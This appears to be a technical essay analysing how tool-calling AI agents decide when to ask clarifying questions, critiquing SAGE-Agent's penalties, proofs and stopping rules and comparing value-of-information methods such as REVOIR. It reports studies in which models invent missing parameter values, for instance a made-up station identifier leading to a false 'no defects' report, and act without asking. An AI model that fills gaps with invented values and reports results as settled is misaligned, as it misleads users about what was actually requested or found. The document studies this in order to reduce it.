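In round 3, the agent knows that the traveller wants economy or first class and considers them equally likely. One more question would settle which. But the agent has already asked about the cabin once, so the penalty cancels the question's whole value, and the agent books one of the two at random.

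The penalty is in the same units as the reward. With a penalty of 0.5, the agent would rather give up 50 percentage points of its chance of success than ask about the same parameter twice. It is more willing to ask about a parameter again when it knows less about it. If the airline also had a premium economy cabin, "not business" would leave three cabins. A second question would then score 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6 in the last round, so the agent would ask it. In general, when one parameter is left and the agent has asked about it once, it asks again only if its best guess has a probability of about 45% or less.

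Questions that cover several parameters make this worse. Suppose the agent asks "Which airport and cabin would you like?" and the traveller replies, "Economy, please." The agent's question still counts as having asked about the airport, so another question about it scores 1/2 − 1/2 = 0. The agent then books Heathrow or Gatwick at random, although the traveller hasn't mentioned an airport.

The count could also cause a problem on a round trip. It is kept for each tool and parameter, so if it carries over from the outbound flight to the return, the agent starts the second booking by penalizing questions it hasn't asked about that flight.

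A smaller penalty fixes the example. With $\alpha$ at 0.1, the agent asks the second cabin question if $\lambda$ is below 0.45. Suri and colleagues recommend values between 0.2 and 0.5, and at 0.2 the question scores 0.3. Their reward formula also seems to include $\lambda$ twice, since it multiplies a cost that already contains $\lambda$ by $\lambda$. Taken literally, this reduces the penalty for the first repeat from 0.5 to 0.25, and an agent that maximised this reward would ask the question.

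Suri and colleagues tested the penalty by running SAGE-Agent with GPT-4o on 70 ambiguous, 70 complete and 70 infeasible requests. Raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 0.5 reduced the number of questions by 18.1% on ambiguous requests, 26.6% on complete ones and 24.2% on infeasible ones, while the measures of accuracy changed by less than 3%. They conclude that the questions it removed were redundant. That may well be right for these tasks, but the user in the experiment was a language model that had the correct values and was told to answer the specific question. Such a user has little reason to say "not business", as someone still making up their mind might.

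### Do the proofs hold?

The appendix of the 2025 paper offers proofs of several properties of the method, but some of these claims are wrong, and others are right for different reasons than the ones given.

A question's value is never negative. Suri and colleagues prove this with Jensen's inequality, which compares the average of a function with the function of the average, but they call the maximum concave when it is convex. Concavity would reverse the inequality and imply that a question's value is never positive. They write down the correct inequality, so only the word is wrong. For SAGE-Agent, a shorter proof is that the best call overall belongs to one of the groups, so the sum of the group maxima includes it.

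The appendix also claims that a question is worth less the more the agent has already learned, a property called submodularity. The example with two airports and three cabins contradicts this.

| Order of questions | Value when the agent asks first | Value of the remaining question afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| cabin, then airport | 1/3 | 1/2 | 5/6 |
| airport, then cabin | 1/6 | 2/3 | 5/6 |

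The airport question is worth 1/6 at the start and 1/2 once the agent knows the cabin. Under the match reward, a ticket in the right cabin to the wrong airport earns nothing, so each answer is worth more once the agent has the other.

The proof mistakenly replaces EVPI with the drop in entropy. In the example, the airport question removes 1 bit of uncertainty whether the agent asks it before or after the cabin question, but its value triples if it comes second. Diminishing returns don't always hold for entropy either. *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2012) gives a counterexample and proves that they hold under certain independence conditions. For SAGE-Agent's questions, entropy does have diminishing returns because the call that the user wants determines every answer, but the agent doesn't rank its questions by entropy.

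Krause and Guestrin proved that the value of information doesn't have diminishing returns in general, even in very simple probability models. Their intuition is that someone may need several observations before it makes sense to change course. According to *Finite-time Analysis for the Knowledge-Gradient Policy* (2016), the value of measuring something again also doesn't have to decline, although it does once the measurements are precise enough.

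Nemhauser and colleagues proved that, when returns diminish, picking the best next observation each time achieves at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible result. SAGE-Agent can't rely on this theorem, though it still picks the best questions in the simple independent case above.

Rising values are a bigger problem for an agent that subtracts a penalty for every question. As with the non-refundable ticket in the previous section, no single question may be worth its penalty, even though the answers together would be worth the total. SAGE-Agent avoids this problem because it doesn't penalize new questions and its minimum score falls with the probability of the best call. With three open parameters that each have two equally likely values, the first question is worth only 1/8, but the minimum is 1/80.

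The proof that the agent always stops asking also assumes that questions lose value as the agent asks more of them, but the conclusion holds without this assumption. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, a third question about the same parameter carries a penalty of at least 1, which is more than any question is worth. The agent can therefore ask about each parameter at most twice, and the limit on the number of questions may stop it sooner.

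### Which way does the stopping factor work?

Suri and colleagues advise that a stopping factor $\alpha$ below 0.1 leads to early termination and one above 0.5 leads to more questions. This appears to be reversed, because the agent stops when the best score is below $\alpha\max_c\pi(c)$, so a larger $\alpha$ raises the threshold and makes the agent stop earlier.

For a new question about an independent parameter, the rule has a simple form. The agent stops if $(1-m_j)/m_j<\alpha$, which is the same as

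$$m_j>\frac{1}{1+\alpha}.$$

With $\alpha$ at 0.1, the agent doesn't ask about the airport if it is more than 91% sure which one is right. This threshold falls to 77% at 0.3 and 67% at 0.5. Suri and colleagues recommend a value between 0.1 and 0.3, depending on how critical the task is. A developer who follows this advice and raises $\alpha$ for an important task will get an agent that guesses more.

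In many cases, the stopping factor $\alpha$ affects only repeated questions. When SAGE-Agent gives every open value the same probability, the most likely value of an open parameter has a probability of at most 1/2, so no $\alpha$ below 1 can stop the agent from asking a new question about it. For example, if the model marks the optional seat as unknown, the agent will eventually ask about that too.

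### One candidate or six?

In the paper's main description of the loop, the agent uses the raw products $w(c)$ as scores, while the algorithm in the appendix divides them by their total, as in the examples above. This difference can change what the agent does, because the agent executes a call as soon as the call's score reaches the threshold.

| What the model proposes | Raw scores | Next step | Normalised scores | Next step |
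|---|---|---|---|---|
| one call, with airport and cabin unknown | 1/6 | consider questions | 1 | execute |
| six calls, all filled in | 1 each | execute | 1/6 each | consider questions |

When there is only one candidate call, its normalised score is always 1, even if half its parameters are blank, so the agent would execute it without asking anything. The booking software would probably reject the call, since the airport and cabin are required, and the agent would then have to recover from the error. Raw scores have the opposite problem, because any call without gaps scores 1, however many equally plausible alternatives there are.

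Even with raw scores, whether the agent asks about a single candidate depends on how it calculates a question's value. If it uses the expected rise in the best score, the cabin question is worth 1/2 − 1/6 = 1/3 and the airport question 1/3 − 1/6 = 1/6, the same as with six calls. If it uses the formula with groups, the one candidate forms one group, so every question is worth 0 and the agent executes the call.

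The formula for updating beliefs has a related flaw, because it multiplies the old belief by the completeness score again after every reply. If one candidate specifies economy and another leaves the cabin open, their raw scores are 1 and 1/3, which normalise to 0.75 and 0.25. If the traveller then answers an unrelated question in a way that fits both candidates, the beliefs shouldn't change, but the formula moves them to 0.9 and 0.1. The algorithm in the appendix avoids this by recalculating the scores from scratch.

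A developer can avoid most of these problems by expanding every candidate into the complete calls it could stand for and then normalising, as in the six-call example. That isn't possible for free text, because nobody can list every passenger's name. If there is only one candidate and it is missing only a name, the agent needs a separate rule that makes it ask.

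## Does ranking over parameters really keep the two uncertainties apart?

Suri and colleagues claim that their method cleanly separates uncertainty about what the user wants from uncertainty about the model. They argue that methods based on a model's sampled responses can't do this, because deciding which responses point to ambiguity depends on the model's abilities.

Suri and colleagues assign probabilities to the tool's parameters instead. If the airport is unknown and the tool accepts two, each airport gets 1/2, even if the model would write "Heathrow" in all of 100 runs. Two models that propose the same candidate calls also get the same scores. This is an advantage over counting answers. But a language model writes the candidate calls, so its mistakes can enter the belief before scoring starts.

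### Four places where the model's judgment enters

| The model decides | Example of a mistake | Effect on the belief |
|---|---|---|
| which parameters are unknown | it fills in Heathrow, though the traveller named no airport | the agent is certain of Heathrow |
| which calls to propose | it proposes only flights, though "London, Friday" could mean a hotel | hotels get a probability of 0 |
| how large a domain is | it treats the airport as free text instead of a choice of two | the airport question overtakes the cabin question |
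| what an answer rules out | it reads "not business" as "economy" | first class disappears |

A wrong domain size can reverse the ranking of the questions. In the earlier example, the cabin question scored 1/3 and the airport question 1/6. If the model treats the airport as free text, the airport question scores about 1/3 and the cabin question less than 0.0001. The tools in the agent experiments come with a table of domains, which limits this problem. For a separate training experiment, Suri and colleagues had a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, judge each domain's size from the tool's description.

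The mistake about "not business" resembles one of their own illustrations, which translates "not business class" into the set {economy, premium}. The `book_flight` tool in their test set offers economy, business and first. The agent keeps only the values that appear in both sets, which leaves economy. It would book economy for someone who wanted first class, without asking again about the cabin. This is probably a slip in the example, but a language model that interprets replies could make the same mistake.

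### When the model fills the gap itself

An invented value does the most damage because it stops the agent from asking the question that would have corrected it. Suppose, as before, that the traveller wants Heathrow with probability 0.6 and economy with probability 0.7, and has mentioned neither. The table shows what happens if the model leaves both parameters unknown, invents the airport, or invents both, assuming that the agent expands unknown values into complete calls before scoring them.

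| What the model writes | Best score at the start | Questions asked | Score at booking | Real chance of the right ticket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| airport and cabin unknown | 1/6 | cabin, airport | 1 | 1 |
| Heathrow, cabin unknown | 1/3 | cabin | 1 | 0.6 |
| Heathrow, economy | 1 | none | 1 | 0.42 |

The agent books with a score of 1 every time. Suri and colleagues prove that their method gives a score of 1 exactly when every parameter has a value. The score measures how complete a call is, and a value the model made up counts as much as one the traveller gave.

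An agent that invents only the airport can look careful because it asks a sensible question about the cabin. It never asks about the airport, because its instructions require each question to be about at least one parameter listed as uncertain, and the airport isn't on that list. The booking software won't return an error either, because Heathrow is a valid airport.

The score is also 1 if the traveller asks for Gatwick on the last Friday in January and the model writes 22 January. That fairly describes the request, which was complete. But the method does not measure model uncertainty, so the agent needs another way to catch the wrong date.

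### How often do models invent values?

Researchers have known about this problem for years. *Learning to Ask* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2024) altered clean requests so that they lacked key information, then checked whether models asked the expected question. With ordinary step-by-step prompting, GPT-4o asked it in 52% of cases, DeepSeek-R1 in 10% and o3-mini in none. Telling the models to check for missing details before each call raised these figures to 90%, 80% and 78%. Suri and colleagues cite this work as a reason to move away from prompting, but their method starts by prompting a language model to identify which values are missing.

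More recent models still invent missing values. Tzanis and Klontzas (2026), in *System 1 agents*, gave nine open-weight models 174 requests for medical and biological software, each missing a required value, and ran each model with and without its reasoning mode. In the worst of the 18 setups, the model invented the missing value for 62.1% of the requests. The setup that did best on the main test, which had no missing values, invented it for 27.6%. With reasoning, eight of the nine models invented values less often, in one case 16 times instead of 99, but the ninth did so more often. The models had no system instructions and nobody to answer questions, so these rates may not carry over to a full agent.

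*Asking Earns Nothing* (Liu and Han, 2026) used the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a widely cited test of tool calling in which many requests appear both complete and with something removed. When the user left out a value, OpenAI's gpt-5.4 still attempted an action such as placing an order on 11.4% of turns, and Google's gemma-4-31B-it did so on 21.7%. A short instruction to act without asking doubled gpt-5.4's rate to 22.8%. Telling the Gemma model to ask first cut its rate to 12.0%.

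So whether a gap stays open can depend on a line or two of instructions. In their training experiment, Suri and colleagues told the model to mark values as unknown if it couldn't determine or reasonably estimate them, but added, "Don't overuse, you can assume defaults where needed." This addition seems sensible because nobody wants questions about every optional setting, but it also encourages the model to assume Heathrow.

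The choice of model also matters. *SilentProbe* (2026) tested how models fill in the parameters of real online services. One service had a parameter whose value no model could know in advance, such as a code for the next page of results. Two models filled it in on every call (58 of 58 and 67 of 67), while five others never did in 72 calls. Given the same request and tool, some of these models would therefore leave a gap in the belief and others would not.

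### What the belief assumes about the user

Even if the model marks every gap correctly, the belief describes the user only as well as its assumptions do.

The first assumption is that all values of an open parameter are equally likely. Suri and colleagues make the same assumption about tools. They call it an unbiased starting point that future work could replace with learned patterns of use. Their test set includes a currency converter that accepts 11 currencies. Suppose someone who nearly always pays in pounds asks, "How much is 200 in euros?", and there is a 95% chance that they mean pounds. Asking which currency they mean is then worth 0.05. The method gives each currency a probability of 1/11 and values the question at 10/11, or 0.91, so it asks. With the true probabilities and a stopping factor of 0.1, it would have assumed pounds. In general, equal probabilities push questions with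 an obvious answer up the ranking when the tool offers many alternatives.

An agent that treats parameters as independent can ask its questions in the wrong order even when its probabilities for each parameter are right. Suppose a traveller will pay extra for business class or for a midday flight, but not for both, which leaves three equally likely combinations: economy early, economy midday and business early. There is a 0.6 probability that the traveller wants Heathrow, whatever the cabin and time. An agent that tracks each parameter separately gives economy and an early flight a probability of 2/3 each.

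| The agent asks about | Expected chance of the right ticket if the parameters were independent | Actual chance |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| airport | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| cabin | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| time | 0.40 | 0.40 |

An agent that assumes independence asks about the airport first. If it can ask only one question, it would do better to ask about the cabin or the time, because the answer to either also gives information about the other. It also overestimates its chance of success at 44%, when the true chance is 33%. The model could preserve the link between cabin and time by proposing the possible tickets as complete calls instead of one call with blanks, but only if it has information about that link.

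The method also assumes every answer is correct. The chance of a wrong answer makes a question less valuable, as in the earlier example of someone booking for a colleague. If two airports are equally likely and the reply is wrong one time in five, asking is worth 0.3, but the method values it at 0.5. It therefore ranks this question the same as a two-option question whose answer the traveller is sure of.

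People sometimes give wrong information. When Wang and colleagues had ten volunteers write 1,000 requests for real online services, 17.3% of the flawed requests contained errors, such as a mistyped password, and 56.0% left out key information. These were opening requests, though, and replies to a direct question may be more accurate.

The method also doesn't allow for a change of mind. After each answer, the new domain is the overlap between the old domain and the answer, so a domain can never grow. If the traveller says "Gatwick" and then "Sorry, I meant Heathrow", the domain is empty and the formula $1/|D_j|$ divides by zero. In the paper's main description, the language model proposes new candidates each round from the whole conversation, which might still get the booking right, but the agent is then relying on the model's reading of the conversation again.

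### Can checks replace the model's judgment?

A defender of the method could say that its assumptions are at least visible. A developer can read the list of candidates, see that the airport is set to Heathrow and ask where that came from. A single confidence score doesn't show these assumptions, and models' stated confidence is often too high.

Some of the inputs don't have to come from the model. Domains can come from the tool's schema or from live data, such as a list of the user's bookings. *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026) reports a test on a factory analytics system whose tools accepted any text, in which the model made up 43% of the identifiers across 72 tool calls. In an earlier case, it invented an identifier for a bonding station, got no records back and reported that the station had no defects. A list of real stations would have ruled out the invented one, but it can't identify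 which real station the user meant. In tests by Tzanis and Klontzas, 5.5% to 19.7% of the language models' calls contained an invented value, but fewer than 1% broke the schema's rules.

Another option is to check each filled value against what the user said, but the check needs careful wording. *CAST* (2026) instructs a model to look for made-up values and accept only values that appear word for word in the allowed sources. A check like this would reject "2026-12-11" for a traveller who wrote "Friday". It might also accept Heathrow, because the tool descriptions are among the allowed sources.

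Tzanis and Klontzas go further and don't let the model write values. Ordinary code collects possible values from the request and the schema, and a model picks from the list. If a required value is missing, the agent asks the user for it with a fixed message. Depending on the model, the system handled 86.2% to 93.7% of the 174 incomplete requests correctly and never invented a value by their definition. But when a required parameter has a fixed list of values, the model has no "not specified" option. The system treats the model's choice as uncertain only if its probability is below 0.5, so it would accept Heathrow at 0.6.

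Using a language model to check filled values has its own weaknesses. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested seven models as judges of these values in *Judges Follow the Reference*. In one test, the judges accepted correct default values 14 to 51 percentage points less often than correct values that appeared in the conversation, even though the defaults were in the tool descriptions they were given. In another test, the researchers removed the source of the right value from the judge's input and left a wrong value visible. All four judges tested tended to score the wrong value higher.

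The judges did much better when a separate model first read the full history, without seeing the proposed value, and wrote down what the value should be and why, or that the history didn't settle it. In the test with the hidden source, they were nearly perfect with this step. An agent could do the same before scoring its candidates. If a second model that hasn't seen "Heathrow" finds that the conversation doesn't settle the airport, the agent would mark the airport as unknown, which would restore the question about it.

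That would probably catch many invented values, but the second model can be wrong too. When Ma and colleagues replaced the right value in its notes with a wrong one, the judges' acceptance of correct values fell by 15 to 57 points on two of the three benchmarks.

### Supplying the full specification

A developer can measure how much of an agent's trouble comes from missing information by running each task twice with the same tools and data, once with an incomplete request and a user who answers questions, and once with a complete request.

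| Complete request | Incomplete request with questions | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| succeeds | succeeds | the agent asked well or guessed right |
| succeeds | fails | it missed the gap, asked the wrong question or misread the answer |
| fails | fails | the model is unreliable on this task, or a fact was missing from the world |
| fails | succeeds | luck, or the conversation helped |

*LHAW*, the method for making complete tasks incomplete, allows this kind of comparison. It reports that letting models ask the user recovered some of the lost success, but generally not all of it. The exception was GPT-5.2 on a set of programming tasks, where asking raised its success by 22 points to 91%.

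The pairs need checking by hand, because the detail removed isn't always one the agent needs. Of 231 pairs that Liu and Han examined, eight were faulty. In two, the missing detail was the user's own ID, which the agent didn't need because the user was already logged in. Each task also needs several runs, since a model may succeed once and fail the next time. And complete requests aren't a perfect baseline, because long lists of requirements can make models less accurate.

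We can apply the test to the agent's belief as well as to the final result. If the belief described only what the user might want, a complete request would leave no parameter unknown and the agent would have nothing to ask. In Suri and colleagues' experiments, SAGE-Agent with GPT-4o asked an average of 1.08 questions per task when requests were complete. Some of these questions may have followed failed calls, but none came from a gap in the request.

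Each pair needs both a complete and an incomplete request, because an agent could score perfectly on either kind alone by never asking or always asking. In the pairs that Liu and Han kept, gpt-5.4 went ahead on 83.4% of the complete requests and held back on 78.0% of the incomplete ones.

A developer can find out which judgment is at fault by replacing the model's judgments with correct ones, one at a time. Tzanis and Klontzas replaced the model in their own system with a component that always gave the right answers, so any remaining failures had to come from the code. For SAGE-Agent, a developer could mark the unknown parameters by hand and leave everything else to the model. If that removes most of the failures, the agent needs a better way to identify unknown parameters, and a better formula for ranking questions won't help much.

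## When is a question worth the user's time?

An agent can use a ranking to choose which question to ask first, but it must also decide whether even that question is worth asking, and when to stop asking and act.

### Four stopping rules

With a confidence threshold, the agent keeps asking questions until it is, say, 90% sure of its best action. With a fixed number of questions, it always asks, for example, three. With a penalty per question, it asks only if the value of the best question exceeds the penalty.

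A fourth rule charges for the length of messages. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues give each message $m$ a budget of $B$ words and charge only for the excess:

$$C(m)=\max\left(0,\ \frac{|m|-B}{B}\right),$$

where $|m|$ is the number of words. In their main experiments, $B$ is 100 for the agent's messages and 50 for the user's. A 40-word question is free, while a 60-word reply costs 0.2, on a scale where a perfect result earns 1. The charge applies to each message separately, so an agent can ask any number of short questions for nothing.

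A fixed number ignores both doubt and stakes. A confidence threshold responds to doubt but not to stakes, and the same goes for SAGE-Agent's stopping factor. A price responds to both, which makes it equivalent to a confidence threshold that moves. *CAPTURE* (2026), a study of agents that store users' preferences, works out the case with two options, where a mistake costs 1, a question costs $\kappa$, and the user's answer is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$. The agent should ask exactly when its own chance of error $e$ is greater than $\kappa+\varepsilon$. If a mistake costs $S$ instead, the condition becomes

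$$e>\frac{\kappa}{S}+\varepsilon.$$

Suppose a question about the London airport takes £3 worth of the traveller's time and the answer is always right.

| Cost of the wrong airport | Ask if less sure than | Agent is 85% sure | Agent is 95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| £10 | 70% | book (expected loss £1.50) | book (£0.50) |
| £100 | 97% | ask (£15) | ask (£5) |

An agent with a fixed 90% confidence threshold would ask at 85% and book at 95%, whatever the ticket costs. It would bother the traveller over a possible £10 mistake, yet take a 5% risk of losing £100 to save £3.

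Developers can tune a threshold, but it may not carry over to another model or setting. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tuned one for three models in two settings, using a measure of certainty that runs from 0 to 1, and the best values ranged from 0.25 to 0.85.

### A price per question in practice

Dong and colleagues apply a penalty for asking questions. In each round, a language model assigns probabilities to the possibilities, such as the animals in a guessing game, and writes a few yes/no or multiple-choice questions. For each question, it predicts how the user would reply if each possibility were true, which gives the probability of each reply. The agent then calculates each question's net value as described earlier.

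They tested this on four tasks with two 2025 models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash. Two of the tasks are the guessing games mentioned earlier. In one, the agent identifies one of 100 animals for a reward of 1. In the other, it identifies one of 15 diseases for a reward of 10, using real conversations between doctors and patients. In the third task, the agent recommends a flight to a user whose past choices it has seen. In the fourth, it shops online from a request with some details removed.

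Two games chosen as illustrations show the effect of the stakes. With a penalty of 0.05 per question, the agent stopped after eight questions about an animal and correctly guessed an alpaca. A 90% confidence threshold would have continued to question 17 and given the same answer. In a medical case, the threshold would have stopped at question nine with a wrong diagnosis of irritable bowel syndrome, while the penalty rule continued to question 13 and diagnosed constipation.

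Dong and colleagues report that their rule matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 comparisons. For Gemini-2.5-Flash, they also varied the penalty for asking a question in the two guessing games. The alternatives had an advantage, because the researchers picked the best setting for them at each penalty after seeing the results.

| Price per question | Best rival | Rival's score | Value rule |
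|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 90% confidence threshold | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | 90% confidence threshold | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | always five questions | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | 50% confidence threshold | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | never asking | 0 | −0.96 |

Losing to a tuned threshold is no great surprise, but the last row is odd. With accurate beliefs, a value rule should on average do at least as well as never asking. Let $V(b)$ be the value of acting now with belief $b$, and $W(b)$ the value of following the rule from there. If the rule says to act, the two are equal. If it says to ask question $q$ at price $c$, then

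$$W(b)=\sum_y p(y\mid q)\,W(b_y)-c\;\ge\;\sum_y p(y\mid q)\,V(b_y)-c\;>\;V(b).$$

The first inequality holds if $W$ is at least $V$ after every reply. This is true once the agent has used its last allowed question and must act, so, working backwards, it is true at every earlier point. The second is the condition for asking. Each question therefore gains more on average than the penalty for asking it, as long as the agent's probabilities are right. Bad luck in a limited number of games could explain some of the loss at 0.20, but the more likely reason is that the agent overestimated how much its questions would help.

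A more detailed table suggests where this happened. For Gemini-2.5-Flash at a price of 0.05, it gives the net score per game, which is the reward minus the price of the questions. The totals differ from those in the price comparison (the value rule scores 4.05 at a price of 0.05, and never asking scores 0.70), but the rule still comes first.

| Rule | Animals right | Questions | Net score | Diagnoses right | Questions | Net score |
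|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| never ask | 1% | 0 | 0.01 | 6% | 0 | 0.60 |
| always five questions | 16% | 5.0 | −0.09 | 29% | 5.0 | 2.65 |
| model decides when to stop | 28% | 4.8 | 0.04 | 37% | 6.4 | 3.38 |
| value rule | 15% | 4.2 | −0.06 | 50% | 7.0 | 4.65 |

The rule's whole advantage came from the diagnoses. In the animal game, it already did slightly worse than never asking.

With accurate beliefs, the agent would not have asked about animals. When all 100 animals are equally likely, a guess has a 1% chance of being right. A question with three possible replies ("yes", "no" and "maybe") can at most triple that chance, so the first question is worth no more than 0.02. In the alpaca game, the first question, "Is the animal a mammal?", is listed with a value of 0.26.

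Dong and colleagues checked the models' probabilities for their top guesses and found them reasonably accurate for animals and less so for diseases. But a model also has to re-estimate its probabilities after each imagined reply. As with the drifting Heathrow estimate earlier, this can create false gains even when the current probabilities are right.

Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) had trouble with the same kind of estimate when they adapted the rule for customer-service agents in *Ask Less, Ask Better*. Their agents asked a question if they estimated that it would raise the probability of the most likely interpretation by more than about 0.27. In a sample of 3,445 decisions by three GPT models, 82% of the best questions passed this test, so the rule blocked few of them. Among the questions that passed, the estimates did not correlate with a separate model's ratings of the questions'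 value. When the number of questions was limited, agents that used the rule scored 4.5 points lower (out of 100) than agents with the same limit and no rule. Zhang and colleagues say these results reflect their implementation, not the original method in its original setting.

### Two questions that only work together

The overestimates may have helped GPT-4.1 in the animal game. A player who halves the list each time can identify any of 100 animals in seven questions, for a total penalty of 0.35 against a reward of 1. But under the rule, an agent considers only the next question, and the first question alone raises the expected reward by less than its 0.05 penalty, so an agent with accurate estimates would never ask it. GPT-4.1 asked 11.5 questions on average and got 74% of the animals right, for a net score of 0.17.

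The earlier example of the non-refundable ticket showed the same problem with just two questions. Each answer there at least reduced the agent's uncertainty, but some answers don't. Suppose two colleagues are flying into London on the same evening, and each is equally likely to land at Heathrow or Gatwick. The agent has to book one car if they land at the same airport and two if they don't. The wrong choice costs £40 and a question costs £3.

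| What the agent learns | Chance of the right booking | Expected loss | Cost of asking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1/2 | £20 | 0 | £20 |
| one colleague's airport | 1/2 | £20 | £3 | £23 |
| both airports | 1 | 0 | £6 | £6 |

Learning one colleague's airport doesn't help predict whether the two match, so asking about either colleague alone has no value and no information gain about the number of cars. The counterexample in *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* has the same structure. Asking "Are you both landing at the same airport?" would settle the number of cars for £3, if the model generates that question.

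*An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information* (2013) offers a partial remedy, designed for diagnostic expert systems. The system first values each question separately and ranks them. If no question is worth more than it costs, the system values the top two together, then the top three, and so on. If any of these groups is worth more than its total cost, the system asks the first question on the list. For the cars, the pair is worth £20 and costs £6, so the agent starts asking. With $n$ questions, the system values only $n$ groups instead of every possible combination. It can miss a useful pair if other questions rank between them.

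### When the user can correct the result

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' system, REVOIR, also looks one question ahead. Unlike Dong and colleagues' agent, it allows for corrections, as in the earlier example of the £5 booking change.

In question answering, a language model writes five guesses at what the user means and scores each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation. Each guess's weight is its score divided by the total. The model then writes five possible questions and simulates how the user would answer each one if each guess were correct. After each simulated answer, it updates the guesses, drafts a response and rates the response against the updated guesses.

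REVOIR compares the value of asking with the value of acting. If the user can correct the result, the value of acting is

$$V_{\text{act}}=R(b)+(1-\max_n w_n)\sum_n w_n\,\big[R(b_n)-C_n\big],$$

where $R(b)$ is the expected reward for responding now, $w_n$ is the weight of guess $n$, $b_n$ is the belief after the correction that a user with that intent would give, and $C_n$ is the cost of that correction. The factor $1-\max_n w_n$ is a rough estimate of the chance that the user will object. An agent that gives too much weight to its favourite guess will therefore also expect too few corrections.

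Suppose that, for the earlier question about who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*, the agent assigns probability 0.6 to the 1967 film and 0.4 to the 2016 one. A right answer is worth 1, and a question or a correction subtracts 0.05.

| | User can't correct | User can correct |
|---|---|---|
| answer for the 1967 film | 0.6 | 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.98 |
| ask which film | 0.95 | 0.95 |

If answering a question takes the user as much effort as correcting a wrong guess, it is better for the agent to guess, because the user has to make a correction only when the guess is wrong. This works for minor details, but a wrong guess about a non-refundable ticket also costs the user the price of the ticket.

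Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on CondAmbigQA, which has 2,000 ambiguous questions, each with a list of possible meanings. GPT-4o-mini played the user and scored the answers from 0 to 1. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B. REVOIR and its information-gain variant had limits of 200 words for the agent and 100 for the user. The variant rewards a more concentrated belief instead of a better answer. ReAct is a common way of prompting an agent to alternate between reasoning and acting.

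| Method | No corrections: questions | Score | With corrections: questions | Corrections | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| answer immediately | 0 | 0.495 | – | – | – |
| ReAct | 3.80 | 0.541 | 4.45 | 0.64 | 0.568 |
| entropy threshold | 3.86 | 0.522 | 9.91 | 1.95 | 0.541 |
| information-gain variant | 5.32 | 0.540 | 5.66 | 1.25 | 0.577 |
| REVOIR | 3.95 | 0.544 | 1.73 | 1.34 | 0.562 |

REVOIR's score is close to those of the other methods and isn't the highest when the user can correct it, but it takes up less of the user's time. It asked fewer than half as many questions when corrections were possible as when they weren't, while the other methods asked more. With GPT-5.4-mini and no corrections, the information-gain variant and the entropy threshold were about as accurate as REVOIR but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

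More reasoning was no substitute for this calculation. With ReAct, GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions at any reasoning effort above the lowest settings, and its scores improved little and unevenly. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suspect that the model uses the extra reasoning to polish its answer instead of considering whether to ask.

When Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had some time to reason, its immediate answers outscored every method that asked questions, because it listed the answers for several meanings at once. For example, when asked who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, it went through four versions of the film. This works well in the test because the scoring doesn't penalise length, and it may suit some users too, but an agent that books flights can't act on several meanings at once.

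Nine people from the researchers' university checked parts of the setup and agreed with the simulated user on whether an answer was satisfactory in 72 of 89 conversations. Most of the disagreement was about rejections, since people upheld only 8 of the simulator's 18. Real users might therefore correct the agent less often, which would make guessing look even better. In the 57 cases where people preferred one of two answers, the automatic scores agreed with them 41 times, which isn't very reassuring given how small the differences in the table are.

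REVOIR's advantage was larger on ADAPT, a simulated household in which an agent cooks for someone with unstated preferences, such as wanting non-dairy milk. The table shows the share of preferences satisfied for people who did not appear in any training data or examples. All the agents use Llama-3.1-70B, and the figures for methods other than REVOIR come from the original ADAPT study.

| Method | Preferences satisfied | Questions |
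|---|---|---|
| never asks | 28.6% | 0 |
| ReAct | 36.8% | 2.4 |
| fine-tuned to ask (Reflection-DPO) | 42.9% | 9.5 |
| always asks | 50.8% | 22.4 |
| REVOIR, weighing whole sets of preferences | 33.0% | 2.0 |
| REVOIR, with a probability for each preference | 49.5% | 2.2 |
| the same, with examples of other people's preferences | 56.0% | 2.0 |
| knows the preferences | 65.5% | 0 |

Without examples, REVOIR did about as well as an agent that always asks, while asking a tenth as many questions. This depended on how it represented its belief, since the same value calculation did no better than ReAct when it weighed complete sets of preferences. REVOIR stopped after about two questions because it estimated no further gain from asking, not because of the penalty for each question, which was only 0.0005.

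### How people make the same choice

People also weigh their doubt against the drawbacks of the alternatives to asking, according to two experiments in *Act or Clarify?* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026). In the first, 125 participants imagined situations such as tending a bar when a customer asks, "What drinks do you have?" They could list all the drinks, list some of them or ask what the customer wanted. With eight drinks, participants asked more often when they had no idea what the customer wanted. With four, they tended to list all the drinks, and doubt made little difference to how often they asked.

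In the second experiment, 120 participants rated how likely they were to ask or act after a request such as "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" in a kitchen with one, two or three cabinets. On a 100-point scale, the rating for asking rose by about 20 points from one cabinet to two and didn't rise further with three. The rating for opening a cabinet without asking fell by 26 points from one cabinet to two and by another 8 with three.

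Stakes had a smaller effect. The rating for asking rose by only about 4.5 points when a mistake was more serious, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer rather than opening the wrong cabinet.

Tsvilodub and colleagues modeled the first experiment by assuming that the chance of asking rises with the expected value of perfect information. Their model fitted the data better than versions that ignored either uncertainty or cost. However, the scenarios were imaginary and the researchers did not vary the cost of asking, so an agent can't use the results to set that cost.

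### What an interruption costs

Zhang and colleagues tried to measure how much questions burden the user. In their formula, each optional question adds 1 point, plus up to 1 for being hard to read and up to 1 for being unnecessary, for instance because the agent could have looked up the answer. A language model judges both. To check the formula, two annotators compared pairs of conversations with equal numbers of questions. In 75% of the comparisons where they saw a difference, they found the conversation with the higher score more tiring.

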